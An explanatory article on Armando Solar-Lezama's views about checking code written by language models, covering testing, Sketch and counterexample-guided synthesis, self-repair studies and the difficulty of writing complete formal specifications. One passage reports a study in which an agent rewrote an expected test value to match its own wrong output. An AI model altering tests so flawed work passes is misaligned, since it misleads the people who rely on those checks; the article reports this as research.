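# Armando Solar-Lezama on trusting code written by language models: checking, specifications and formal verification

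## Who Solar-Lezama is and what he has said in public

Armando Solar-Lezama is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He works on program synthesis, the automatic production of programs that meet a stated requirement. He built one of the field's formative systems, Sketch, in which a programmer writes part of the code and a tool fills in the rest. For years the subject interested mainly researchers in programming languages, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and language models began to write code for anyone who asked. Companies soon had large amounts of code that no person had written and had to decide how far to trust it. Solar-Lezama has spoken about this in interviews and lectures since 2023. His central argument is that people and tools can run code, test it, analyze it and sometimes prove it correct, and that they cannot check prose in these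 ways.

### Career

When Solar-Lezama was a boy, his teachers would fail him for handing in code too complex for the assignment, Woods writes in *The Reality & Potential of Program Synthesis with Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*. He took a bachelor's degree at Texas A&M in three years and went to the University of California, Berkeley, to work on large parallel computers. There he became interested in whether a machine could make some of the low-level decisions that go into a program, which led to his doctoral project, Sketch. He finished the doctorate in 2008, joined MIT the same year and started the Computer Assisted Programming Group, which he still leads.

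SIGPLAN, the programming-languages section of the Association for Computing Machinery, later gave him its Robin Milner Young Researcher Award for his part in reviving program synthesis. MIT CSAIL's *Solar-Lezama wins Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* quotes SIGPLAN's judgment that Sketch set the "template for subsequent program synthesis approaches". In an interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances, he said that Sketch drew researchers to a neglected field, but that it worked better as an engine inside other tools than as an everyday aid. Programmers using it still had to write a fair bit of code, he said, and they needed skill to judge which parts to leave to the tool.

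He is also associate director and chief operating officer of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), which has more than 1,700 people according to MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Key Takeaways 2025 CSAIL Alliances Annual Meeting* (2025). CSAIL Alliances, the laboratory's membership program for companies, published several of the interviews and summaries discussed below. In much of the record, an MIT office is presenting an MIT officer to corporate members, and its summaries are partly publicity.

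His largest project of recent years was more about science than software. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) chose "Understanding the World Through Code", with Solar-Lezama as lead investigator and five partner universities, for a program that pays up to $10 million over five years. Grantome, a site that collects grant records, lists the budget period as April 2020 to March 2025. The team wanted machines to turn data into scientific theories in the form of code, close to the models that scientists write by hand. Its test areas included organic chemistry, biochemistry and cognitive science. Its approach, usually called neurosymbolic programming, was to combine deep learning with symbolic reasoning, which uses exact methods such as search, program analysis and proof.

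### How a language model writes code, and how to check it

A language model produces code the way it produces any text. Given the request and what it has written so far, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, appends it and repeats. Its first training taught it to continue text, including a lot of code, as people had continued it. Further training can reward programs that pass tests, and coding agents run their programs and fix the resulting errors. But the basic loop has no step that compares the finished program with what the user wanted. *(Verifiable) AI is a Compiler* (2025) points out that the same request can yield different code on two runs, with no guarantee that either version matches the intent.

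Some of the resulting mistakes are easy to notice. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) describes a model that works on a company's private code and calls functions that do not exist there, which makes the automatic build fail. Mistakes that are harder to notice are worse. In the same article, Alex Gu, a doctoral student at MIT and a co-author of Solar-Lezama's, speaks of "hallucinated logic that compiles, but collapses in production".

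A small example, not Solar-Lezama's, shows how this happens. Suppose someone asks a model for a function that recognizes leap years, and it returns one that answers "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4. The code is short and looks right. It gives correct answers for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and even for 2000. It is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

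Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. The leap-year function is wrong for three years in every 400, so a test of one randomly chosen year has a 0.75% chance of exposing the fault. Testing a hundred randomly chosen years raises the chance to 1 − 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 53%. A tester who knows the calendar will try 1900 first, but that requires knowing where the fault is likely to be. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit whole numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

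Formal verification produces a machine-checked proof that a program meets a formal specification, so it covers every input without running the program on each one. For the leap-year function, the specification could require that, for every whole number *y*, the program answers "yes" exactly when *y* is divisible by 4 and either is not divisible by 100 or is divisible by 400. To verify the faulty version, a tool would have to prove that every year divisible by 4 also meets the second condition. No such proof exists, because 1900 is a counterexample, an input on which the program breaks its specification. Once someone adds the century rule to the code, the proof succeeds and covers every year. A 2026 university lecture, *Verification and LLMs*, adds that a verifier must be sound, meaning that it must never accept a false statement about the program as proved.

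A proof guarantees only that the code meets its specification. If the person who wrote the specification had also forgotten the century rule, the faulty function would have passed verification.

A specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be a logical formula, a sentence in English or a handful of examples. Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that one of Solar-Lezama's students worked on, derives a small program from a few examples of the result a user wants. Fitzgerald (2020), in *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, defines program synthesis as automatically finding a program that implements a given specification, and says the main difficulty is that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In the CSAIL Alliances interview, Solar-Lezama emphasized the user's need, saying the core of the field is whether "we generate pieces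 of code that behave in very specific ways" that somebody needs.

By that definition, a language model that writes code on request is also a synthesizer, with plain English as its specification. It accepts far looser requests than older tools did, but gives no assurance about the result. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names the same two weaknesses as the main obstacles to AI-written code: the difficulty of specifying goals, and hallucination.

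### The public record

Solar-Lezama was arguing for a mixture of learned and exact methods well before ChatGPT. In the abstract of a talk at a programming-languages conference in June 2020, he described machine learning as a way to strengthen traditional synthesis techniques "without necessarily replacing them". Two other items from his earlier work are available mainly as listings: a 15-minute talk from February 2021 and an undated episode of the podcast The Thesis Review about his dissertation.

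The fullest source is the CSAIL Alliances interview with Steve Lewis, which has a complete transcript. It covers the meaning of program synthesis, the prospects for automating programming, Sketch, what neural networks can and cannot add, and his argument about checking code. The transcript is undated, but the interview probably took place in the first half of 2023. Solar-Lezama mentions ChatGPT and says that AlphaCode, a system from Google's DeepMind that solved programming-competition problems, "came out last summer". DeepMind presented AlphaCode in 2022, and by autumn 2023 "last summer" would have suggested that year's summer. MIT CSAIL Alliances' dated episode list, *CSAIL Alliances Podcasts*, runs to 17 January 2023 and does not include him. A later link to Woods's profile, which draws on the interview, carries the tag "armando23".

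The transcript is close to raw speech and includes slips such as "humans and the loop". Woods tidied the quotations in her profile and included remarks missing from the transcript, such as one about early "hostility" to program synthesis, so she evidently had more of the conversation than CSAIL Alliances published. Where the two versions differ, the transcript is the better guide to his wording.

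Two more items date from 2023. On 3 April, Solar-Lezama gave a lecture at INSAIT, a research institute in Bulgaria, for which the slides and a first-person abstract are available. In the abstract of *AI will program itself*, Solar-Lezama (2023) argued that machines that use code to represent knowledge could be "more reliable, more introspective and ultimately more useful". The other item is YASP's *Armando Solar Lezama* (2023), an episode of Yet Another Science Podcast from 20 June. At 1 hour 58 minutes, it is by far the longest recording. The accompanying text is a list of chapter titles, including "Fear of AI, Building Systems with Safe AI", which identify topics but are not evidence of his opinions on them.

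In November 2024 Sarah Kessler of the New York Times interviewed Solar-Lezama for an article on whether people should still learn to code, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Should you still learn to code in an AI world?* (2024). The article quotes him directly once, saying that current models do not know how to reason about a piece of code or track down a bug across a large system. Kessler paraphrases the rest of his views, including his optimism about programming careers.

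The record for 2025 is longer, though less of it is openly available. In March he and nine co-authors released *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which surveys the tasks that make up software engineering, the bottlenecks for AI and the research that might remove them. A version for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), lists seven authors. He put his name to the positions in both papers, though the phrasing may be a colleague's.

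Days later he gave two talks for the MIT Industrial Liaison Program, which connects the university with companies. The first, on 1 April, was Solar-Lezama's *How AI is Transforming Software Engineering* (2025), which has a 23-minute recording. The abstract lists "the challenges of ensuring control, reliability, and trust in AI-generated code" among the topics, and none of the other announcements addresses trust as directly. The second talk opened a forum on 2 April and ran just under 40 minutes, according to MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *Prof. Armando Solar Lezama*. Its abstract, in MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *MIT AI in Software Engineering Forum* (2025), is more general and covers "current capabilities, challenges, and future potential". MIT keeps the recordings behind a login. Both abstracts are in the third person and the future tense and describe what he was going to cover,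 so they cannot support any claim about what he concluded.

He also gave a keynote, "The Neurosymbolic Future of AI for Programming", at the 2025 annual meeting of CSAIL Alliances. The slides require a login, but MIT CSAIL Alliances published a summary with one direct quotation. In it, he says AI code generation has made "enormous strides" but sees "plenty of scope for research" before it frees people from the drudgery of coding. The summary lists five tools from his laboratory, including LINC and CRUXEval. In LINC, an example of the neurosymbolic approach, a language model translates ordinary sentences into formal logic and a theorem prover then draws the conclusions. CRUXEval measures how well models understand code by asking them to predict the output of a short Python program, or to find an input that produces a given output.

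On 16 July 2025 MIT published its article about the survey, which quotes him directly several times. In it he objected to accounts that reduce software engineering to "the undergrad programming part", in which someone hands a programmer a specification for a little function and the programmer implements it. The remark matters for his argument about checking because a little function with a ready specification is also the easiest case to check.

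The most recent interview is *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Armando Solar-Lezama*, a 36-minute podcast hosted by Kara Miller and released by MIT CSAIL Alliances on 21 April 2026. According to the organizer's description, it covers AI agents, neurosymbolic programming and "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write a program from conversational requests. The description opens by paraphrasing his view that there are three camps in the discussion of AI, "the utopian thinkers, the alarmists, and the skeptics", and that all of them are wrong.

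The description does not identify anyone in the three camps or give his reasons for rejecting each. In July 2025 he said that the field had made "tremendous progress" and that there was "a long way to go" to full automation. These remarks suggest that he disagrees with skeptics who deny the progress and utopians who think the work is nearly done, though connecting them to the description is an inference. They do not explain his objection to the alarmists.

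The episode's web page has no transcript, but Woods (2026) quotes long passages of the conversation in *Training the Next Generation of Computer Scientists with MIT Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*, an article of 22 May. Most of these passages are about teaching. Solar-Lezama wants students to know the basics so well that they can tell at once when a tool's answer looks wrong, and he expects graduates to supervise such tools from their first day at work. In one passage directly relevant to checking, he explains that models improve fastest on tasks where someone can quickly confirm that an answer is correct, because it is easy to train them on those tasks.

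## Why generated code can be checked, and how the checking works

### The argument in the interview

Solar-Lezama makes his argument, which has four premises and a conclusion, in only a few sentences of his interview with MIT CSAIL Alliances. Steve Lewis asked him how deep learning had affected program synthesis, and in answering he went on to discuss what neural networks could not do well.

Small errors matter more in code than in prose. Readers can still understand a text that is "a little bit wrong but correct enough", but a program with one wrong condition gives wrong answers, as the leap-year function does for 1900. Solar-Lezama mentioned this as a difficulty for anyone who generates code. It is a reason to check generated code, but it does not show that checking is possible.

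People can also run, test, analyze and verify code, whereas with text, Solar-Lezama said, it is "very hard to get at the ground truth". In their 2025 survey, Gu and colleagues describe tests that do more than compare outputs with known answers. A property-based test checks a general rule, for example that a sorted list contains the same items as the original. Fuzzing runs a program on unexpected inputs, often for a long time, to find failures. Google's fuzzing service found a memory error in FreeType, a font library on more than a billion devices, within hours of the change that caused it. Analysis examines code without running it. A compiler does a simple form of this when it rejects a call to a function that does not exist.

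Code and prose differ only in degree in how well they can be checked. An editor can check a date in an article, and no test can settle whether code is easy to read. Gu and colleagues similarly note that the goals of refactoring (rewriting working code to make it clearer or easier to extend) can be hard to quantify. What a program does when it runs can be checked, provided someone has stated what it should do.

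Solar-Lezama added that neural networks are very good at recognizing that a new problem resembles one they know how to solve, but "not so good" at working out exactly what each line of code does and how it affects the others. Models have improved greatly since he said this, but the weakness remains. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports a test in which 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties. Of 6,994 answers, 1,217 (about 17%) were wrong, and in 1,069 of those the model had approved a program that violated the property. The most common failure was overlooking an edge case, the mistake that would lead someone to approve the faulty leap-year function. Orvalho (2026) found that even leading models often change their predictions about a program after edits that don't affect its behavior, such as renaming a variable.

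Formal methods supply the exact reasoning that neural networks lack, so Solar-Lezama wanted to combine the two, which is the idea behind neurosymbolic programming. In the interview, he presented how to "bring those two together" as a research question.

In his recorded words, Solar-Lezama does not make the stronger claim that tools must check whatever a language model writes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) do make that claim about code-generating systems in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post for OpenAI: "we must check their work". In the same interview, Solar-Lezama said that ChatGPT would do "a great job" of writing a program for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and he did not add that anyone should check the result. The description of his 2026 podcast, MIT CSAIL Alliances' *How Enterprises are Getting AI Wrong with MIT CSAIL Professor Armando Solar-Lezama*,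 includes a warning against using AI agents in high-stakes settings without understanding the risks, but that warning is about attacks on agents, and the description does not mention checking generated code.

His premises only partly support the stronger claim. They show that checking is possible and that a model will sometimes get exact details wrong. The conclusion that tools must check the output also requires assuming that the harm from an undetected error would outweigh the effort of checking, and that no easier method would catch the error. Both assumptions are plausible for software that moves money between bank accounts, but much less so for a script that someone runs once to rename copies of holiday photos.

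### How Sketch fills holes

Sketch dates from long before language models could write useful programs, and it shows what exact methods can contribute. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues say in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* that the compiler guarantees the completed program meets a specification the programmer writes separately.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a two-line example. The first line sets y to x × ??, where ?? is a hole, and the second asserts that y equals x + x. The synthesizer fills the hole with 2, which makes the assertion true for every x. The assertion is the specification. For harder problems, the programmer can provide tests or a reference implementation, which is a simple and perhaps slow program whose results the finished code must match. Programmers write all of this as code, so they don't have to learn a separate logical notation.

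In general, the problem is to find hole values *h* that make program *P* meet its specification on every input *x*. In symbols, this is ∃*h* ∀*x* Q(*h*, *x*), where Q(*h*, *x*) means that *P* with holes *h* behaves correctly on *x*. Trying every combination is infeasible because even a simple sketch can have 2³² inputs, and some sketches have more than 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill the holes.

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) avoids most of this work. It keeps a short list of inputs and adds to the list only when a candidate fails:

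1. Put one random input on the list.
2. The synthesizer looks for hole values that work for every input on the list. If there are none, the sketch has no solution and the loop stops.
3. The verifier looks for any input on which this candidate breaks the specification. If there is none, the loop returns the candidate as the finished program.
4. If the verifier finds such an input, the loop adds this counterexample to the list and goes back to step 2.

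Suppose a programmer wants f(x) = 2x + 6 and writes the sketch f(x) = (x + a) × b, with holes a and b. If each hole can be any whole number from 0 to 15, there are 256 ways to fill them. The loop starts with x = 0, where the right answer is 6, so a × b must equal 6. Four pairs of numbers satisfy this, and the synthesizer tries a = 6, b = 1.

That candidate computes x + 6. The verifier searches for an input where x + 6 differs from 2x + 6 and returns x = 1, where f gives 7 instead of 8. The synthesizer now has two constraints, a × b = 6 and (1 + a) × b = 8. Multiplying out the second gives b + a × b = 8, so b = 2 and a = 3. This time the verifier finds no counterexample, because (x + 3) × 2 equals 2x + 6 for every x.

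Two inputs were enough to eliminate 255 of the 256 candidates. If the programmer had asked for 2x + 5, the same two inputs would have eliminated all of them, and the synthesizer would have reported that the sketch had no solution.

CEGIS depends on the hypothesis that, for most sketches, a few inputs cover all the corner cases. Solar-Lezama calls this hypothesis empirical, and it does not always hold. When the task was to fill in an addition table for two 4-bit numbers, the loop needed all 256 inputs, because each one gave information about only one entry. CEGIS did much better on AES, a standard encryption method, where Sketch had to fill lookup tables containing 32,768 unknown bits. It succeeded after 655 rounds, spending about 13 minutes proposing candidates and 66 minutes checking them. The resulting code took about 8% longer to run than a hand-optimized version and was more than 900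 times faster than the reference implementation.

The algebra in the worked example proves the answer for every x, but Sketch's verifier checks only inputs up to a bound that the user sets. For most of the whole-number problems in the 2012 paper, it checked inputs from 0 to 8. The programs were correct beyond that range, but Solar-Lezama could establish this only by examining them by hand.

The loop is also guaranteed to stop only if the hole values are bounded. One sketch in the paper could be completed only by a whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No such number exists, but some number always fits the digits checked so far, so without a bound the loop would keep trying larger numbers.

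### A language model as the proposer

A language model can generate the candidates instead of the synthesizer. The verifier's guarantee stays the same because the verifier checks only the candidate against the specification. In the example above, the same algebra would prove a model's proposal of a = 3, b = 2 correct, and the input x = 1 would still refute a = 6, b = 1.

Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, describes a similar separation in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Automated procedures search for a proof, and a small independent program called the kernel checks the completed proof. Engineers therefore have to trust the kernel and the specification, but not whatever produced the proof.

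The search, however, becomes less dependable. In CEGIS every new candidate must fit all the counterexamples found so far, so a rejected candidate cannot return and a finite set of candidates eventually runs out. A language model receives the counterexample as more text in its prompt, and it may fix that case and break another, or write almost the same program again. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) measured this repetition in small models writing short Python functions. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when the model received only the original request again.

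A loop of this kind may therefore fail to produce an accepted program even when a correct one exists. But if the verifier is sound, any program the loop returns will satisfy the specification.

Polgreen presents experiments with such a loop in *Making The Most Out Of Large Language Models For Program Synthesis*. GPT-3.5 proposed solutions to problems from a program synthesis competition, a verifier checked them, and the model tried again after each failure. The researchers stopped after six rounds because later rounds solved few more problems. The model on its own did worse than a leading conventional solver.

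The researchers then used the model's wrong answers to guide an exact search. For a function that returns the larger of x and y, the guess "if x ≥ 0 then x, otherwise y" is wrong but has the right structure. They counted how often each building block appeared in the model's guesses and turned the counts into probabilities. The search tried the more likely combinations first, and the verifier checked the results. The model and the search together solved more problems than either did alone. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is a clear example of neurosymbolic programming because the model's guesses indicated what kind of program to look for and exact methods worked out the details.

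### Why programmers did not adopt Sketch

Solar-Lezama's own experience with Sketch is a reason to doubt formal tools, because a guarantee has little practical value if programmers find it too laborious to obtain. He admitted in the interview that Sketch did little to make programming easier, and he had already described some of the reasons in 2012. Programmers had to list the possible contents of a hole and could easily leave out one that the solution needed. When the synthesizer failed, they had trouble finding the mistake, because a partial program can be harder to debug than a complete one. Sketches for data structures also required a lot of routine code before the synthesizer could help. He called the lack of research on whether Sketch made programmers more productive one of the work's "great omissions".

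These complaints are mostly about writing the sketch, and a language model can now do much of that work from an ordinary request. Solar-Lezama says Sketch worked well inside other tools when the same kind of problem came up repeatedly, because an expert could build a specialized synthesizer once for others to use. A coding agent that runs a verifier in the background would use formal methods in much the same way, though he was not discussing such agents. The agent would still need a correct and complete specification.

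### Can a model check its own code?

If a language model could reliably find and fix its own mistakes, separate checking tools would matter less. Olausson, Inala, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama programming problems that came with tests. The model wrote a program and the researchers ran the tests. If the program failed, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The model did not have to discover that its program was wrong, because the tests showed this.

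Repair requires extra attempts, so Olausson and colleagues compared it with using the same number of attempts to write new programs. The gains were often modest and sometimes absent. On one set of problems, GPT-4 did 5% better with repair when it wrote ten programs and tried to repair each failure once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs of each.

The researchers suspected that the main weakness was the model's explanation of the error. They asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs and gave those explanations to the model. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's own explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human explanations in 7 of 80.

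Newer models are better at repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 and allowed up to four repairs per program. Repair raised every model's score, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one standard set of problems and by 16 to 30 on another. Logical mistakes remained the hardest to fix, with a success rate of about 45%.

Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. To isolate that effect, Verma compared repair with asking the same question again. After up to eight retries, the smallest model had solved 74.9% of the tasks by starting afresh and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results. A message that said only that the program was wrong also led to 68.8%. For the largest model in the study, which is still small by current standards, the methods were statistically tied. Verma found that the penalty for seeing a failed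 program shrank as a model's first attempts improved, and Arimbur likewise concluded that repair is more worthwhile in more capable models.

In all these experiments the tests came from outside the model. Coding agents often write their own tests, which are much weaker evidence that the code is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. When different runs at the same stage were compared, the hidden pass rate was only slightly higher if the agent's final tests had passed (52.9%) than if they had failed (47.9%). Roughly a tenth of the failures came from mismatched interfaces, such as missing names or wrong parameter types, rather than faulty logic.

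One reason is that the same misunderstanding can affect both the program and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 cases in which agents had finished engineering simulations that then failed an independent evaluation. In one, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and calculated the expected test results from the same misinterpretation. In another, it replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often this happens.

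Companies still use models to review code. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that an OpenAI model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive. That suggests developers find the reviews useful, but it does not measure how many faults the reviews miss. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt asked them to explain their verdict and propose corrections. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes self-review as "utility without guarantee" and finds feedback from running the code more effective.

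A separate verifier can guarantee that code meets its specification, but the specification itself can still reflect a model's misunderstanding. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) tested models that had to write both the specification and the code, and found that their specifications were a major bottleneck.

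## What a specification must say, and who decides it

To write a specification, someone has to know what the software should do. Solar-Lezama told MIT CSAIL Alliances that finding this out is often a big part of designing large applications. A person who wants a list of numbers sorted can state the goal in a sentence. Microsoft Word, by contrast, he said, involves so many behaviors that its designers must keep working out "what is the right thing for this piece of code to do". They have to ask people which functions they really need, how they do the work the software will support, and which trade-offs they can accept.

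Proving that a program meets its specification doesn't settle what the specification should say. Suppose a clinic wants a booking program. The receptionists want to book two patients into popular slots because some patients never turn up, but the doctors want one patient per slot. A verifier could prove that a program follows either rule, but the clinic would still have to choose one.

Solar-Lezama said that program synthesis works best where people already have a good way to convey what they want. One case he gave was extracting data from a long log file, which a user can often specify by giving examples, as in Flash Fill.

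### What a request leaves open

Most requests to a language model are in ordinary English, which is less precise than code. In their 2025 survey, Gu, Solar-Lezama and colleagues point out that such requests leave many choices open. Programmers used to make those choices themselves or ask a colleague. A model makes them silently as it writes, and longer programs contain more of them.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A typical model writes a program that keeps one copy. A user who wanted the repeated numbers dropped gets neat code that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

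Other omissions are harder to notice because users take the missing information for granted. Gu and colleagues describe a request to make astropy, a Python library for astronomers, load data from a new file format. Developers who add a format normally write code to read and save files in it, but the models that attempted the task wrote only the reading part. Users also seldom say how much speed they would give up for code that is easier to maintain. Gu and colleagues say a model can guess some missing details, such as that an academic's website needs a list of publications, but should ask before including the person's grade average. They found that models rarely ask users about details like these.

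In MIT's July 2025 article about the survey, Alex Gu said that a model should defer to the user when appropriate and be able to show which parts of its code it has lower confidence in. He also said the researchers wanted to "amplify" programmers, not replace them. A repost of the article wrongly credits the second remark to Solar-Lezama.

### What a complete specification contains

Full functional verification means proving that a program meets a complete specification of its behavior. Gu and colleagues say the main difficulty is writing a specification that includes every property that matters. It is easy to miss one, for example when specifying a sorting program.

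Suppose a program receives [3, 1, 2] and should return [1, 2, 3]. An obvious specification is that no element of the output may be larger than the one after it. The empty list meets this requirement because it has no elements to be out of order, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification.

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list but still allows [0, 0, 0], because it doesn't connect the values in the two lists. The specification should require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. This excludes both wrong answers and leaves only [1, 2, 3].

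For an input list *a* and an output list *b*, the complete specification has two conditions:

- *b*[*i*] ≤ *b*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*
- count(*v*, *b*) = count(*v*, *a*) for every value *v*

The rule about length is now unnecessary, because lists with the same counts have the same length. The counts matter when a value repeats. For the input [2, 1, 2], a specification that required only order, equal length and the same set of values would wrongly accept [1, 1, 2].

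*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies a variant of the task, a function that sorts only the elements at every third position. The specification has to require that the output contains the same elements and that those at the chosen positions are in order. It must also state that all the others stay where they were.

Most specifications also include a precondition, which states the inputs the program must handle, and the proof covers only those inputs. If no input can satisfy the precondition, every program passes, because there is no input on which it could fail. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, built a specification with this fault to see whether common tests would catch it. In the tests, it accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, yet it accepted none of the inputs the program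 was supposed to handle. Because the fault was deliberate, the example does not show how often models make this mistake.

Whether a specification is complete depends on what people have decided they care about. Even the two-condition sorting specification leaves some questions open. Someone who sorts customer records by surname may want two people called Smith to stay in their original order, and someone else may need the result within a second.

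### Proving only some properties

Property verification requires less of the person writing the specification. It proves a few chosen properties, for example that a program always finishes, that it never writes past the end of a block of memory, or that two threads never enter the same critical section at once. Many programs need the same properties, so experts can define them once. But the guarantee is narrow. A sorting function that always returns an empty list can be proved to finish and to use memory safely, even though it doesn't sort.

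As another drawback, the survey emphasizes that property checks often reject correct code. A tool that guarantees a property has to reject any program it cannot show has that property, and some of those programs are correct. The survey's main example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler enforces strict memory rules and rejects some programs that would have run correctly.

They also discuss Coverity, a commercial tool that scans source code for problems such as memory corruption. Its developers reported in 2010 that once more than 30% of the warnings were false, users ignored the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false alarms. Upgrades also caused trouble because a new version could give different results for the same code.

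Coverity looks for likely errors and does not prove that none exist, so lessons from it apply only partly to formal verification. The 30% figure also reflects people's patience with false warnings. A coding agent could work through every warning, though it would use computing time on the false ones and might rewrite code that was already correct.

### Can language models write specifications?

People who find complete specifications hard to write could ask a language model to draft them. Three studies from 2026 tested how well this works, though none included the newest models of late 2026. All three distinguish a specification that leads to a successful proof from one that captures what the user meant.

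Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave six models 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The models had to write specifications, not solutions, and could use a verifier and a few sample tests while working. The researchers converted each specification into a program that accepts or rejects given inputs and outputs, then ran it on hidden tests, including cases that contestants had devised to break one another's solutions.

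They illustrate the possible errors with the simpler task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the list is [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and the number is 20, the answer is position 1, counting from 0. A specification that requires only that the chosen position contain 20 is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. One that requires each element to be larger than the one before it is too strict about inputs and rejects this valid list.

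The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. The other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and they often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. When the researchers asked a language model to judge the specifications, it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a more dangerous situation, in which the model also sees a program that may be wrong. They used 1,403 C programs written by people, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models wrote specifications from a program and its English requirement, without being told whether the program was correct. If the program is wrong, an attempt to prove that it meets a good specification should fail.

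Each model wrote a specification that the researchers classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the other specifications had invalid syntax, misstated the requirement or were too complex to classify. The verifier accepted the wrong program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. In 111 of those cases the model had written the program's mistaken behavior into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to expose the error. GPT-5.5 had the fewest such cases, 33 out of 903 attempts.

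These results probably understate what the models could do. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, some of which may have been right.

One of their examples shows why a successful proof can be poor evidence. The task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a ring of cells at each step, and the program correctly used the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and the verifier accepted the program at once because the specification merely repeated the code. When it was also given the requirement, it described the figure step by step, and the verifier could not prove that the formula matched. Across the correct programs, 22.7% of specifications led to a proof when the models were given only the code, compared with 18.5% when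 they were given the requirement too.

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, four models wrote both the specification and the code for 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed verification. Only 44.1% passed and also had a specification that covered every requirement on the researchers' list. In one Python task, the function had to return *x* if a condition was true and *y* if it was false. The model's specification mentioned only the true case, so a program could have returned anything in the false case and still passed.

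Low scores in this field can also reflect weak provers. Yang and colleagues accepted a specification only if a model could prove that it allowed the right answers in a set of tests. The best model's specifications met this standard on 28% of 164 tasks. But given specifications written by human experts, the same model completed the required proofs for only 30%. A failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or just that the model couldn't find a proof.

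### When a proof establishes the wrong thing

Critics of formal verification object that verified code can still be wrong, and that the word "verified" may stop people from looking further. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (Wang and Sun, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. Wang and Sun's system produced 298 C programs that passed verification, but they rejected 51 of the specifications (17%) after comparing them with the original requirements. Seventeen of the rejected specifications contained only general conditions, such as safe use of memory or a permitted range of results. The standard was lenient, since a specification could pass by covering just one branch of the required behavior.

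A proof can also rest on a false assumption. A proof about source code usually assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the hardware runs it as designed. Some proofs show only that the answer is right if the program finishes, not that it finishes. Others simplify arithmetic. Wang and Sun ran their verifier in a mode that treats decimal calculations as exact, but ordinary computers round them, so adding 0.1 and 0.2 does not give exactly 0.3.

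Tools can remove some of these assumptions, but not all. CompCert, which Gu and colleagues cite, is a C compiler with its own machine-checked proof of correctness. Someone still has to judge whether the remaining assumptions are reasonable.

Solar-Lezama can still be right that people can check code in ways they cannot check prose, but they also have to check the specification and the assumptions. Supporters of formal verification suggest several ways to do this.

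One option is for people to review the specification, which can be much shorter than the program. The sorting specification has two conditions, while a fast sorting program may take dozens of lines. But even experts can misjudge a short specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", although an empty result always satisfies it.

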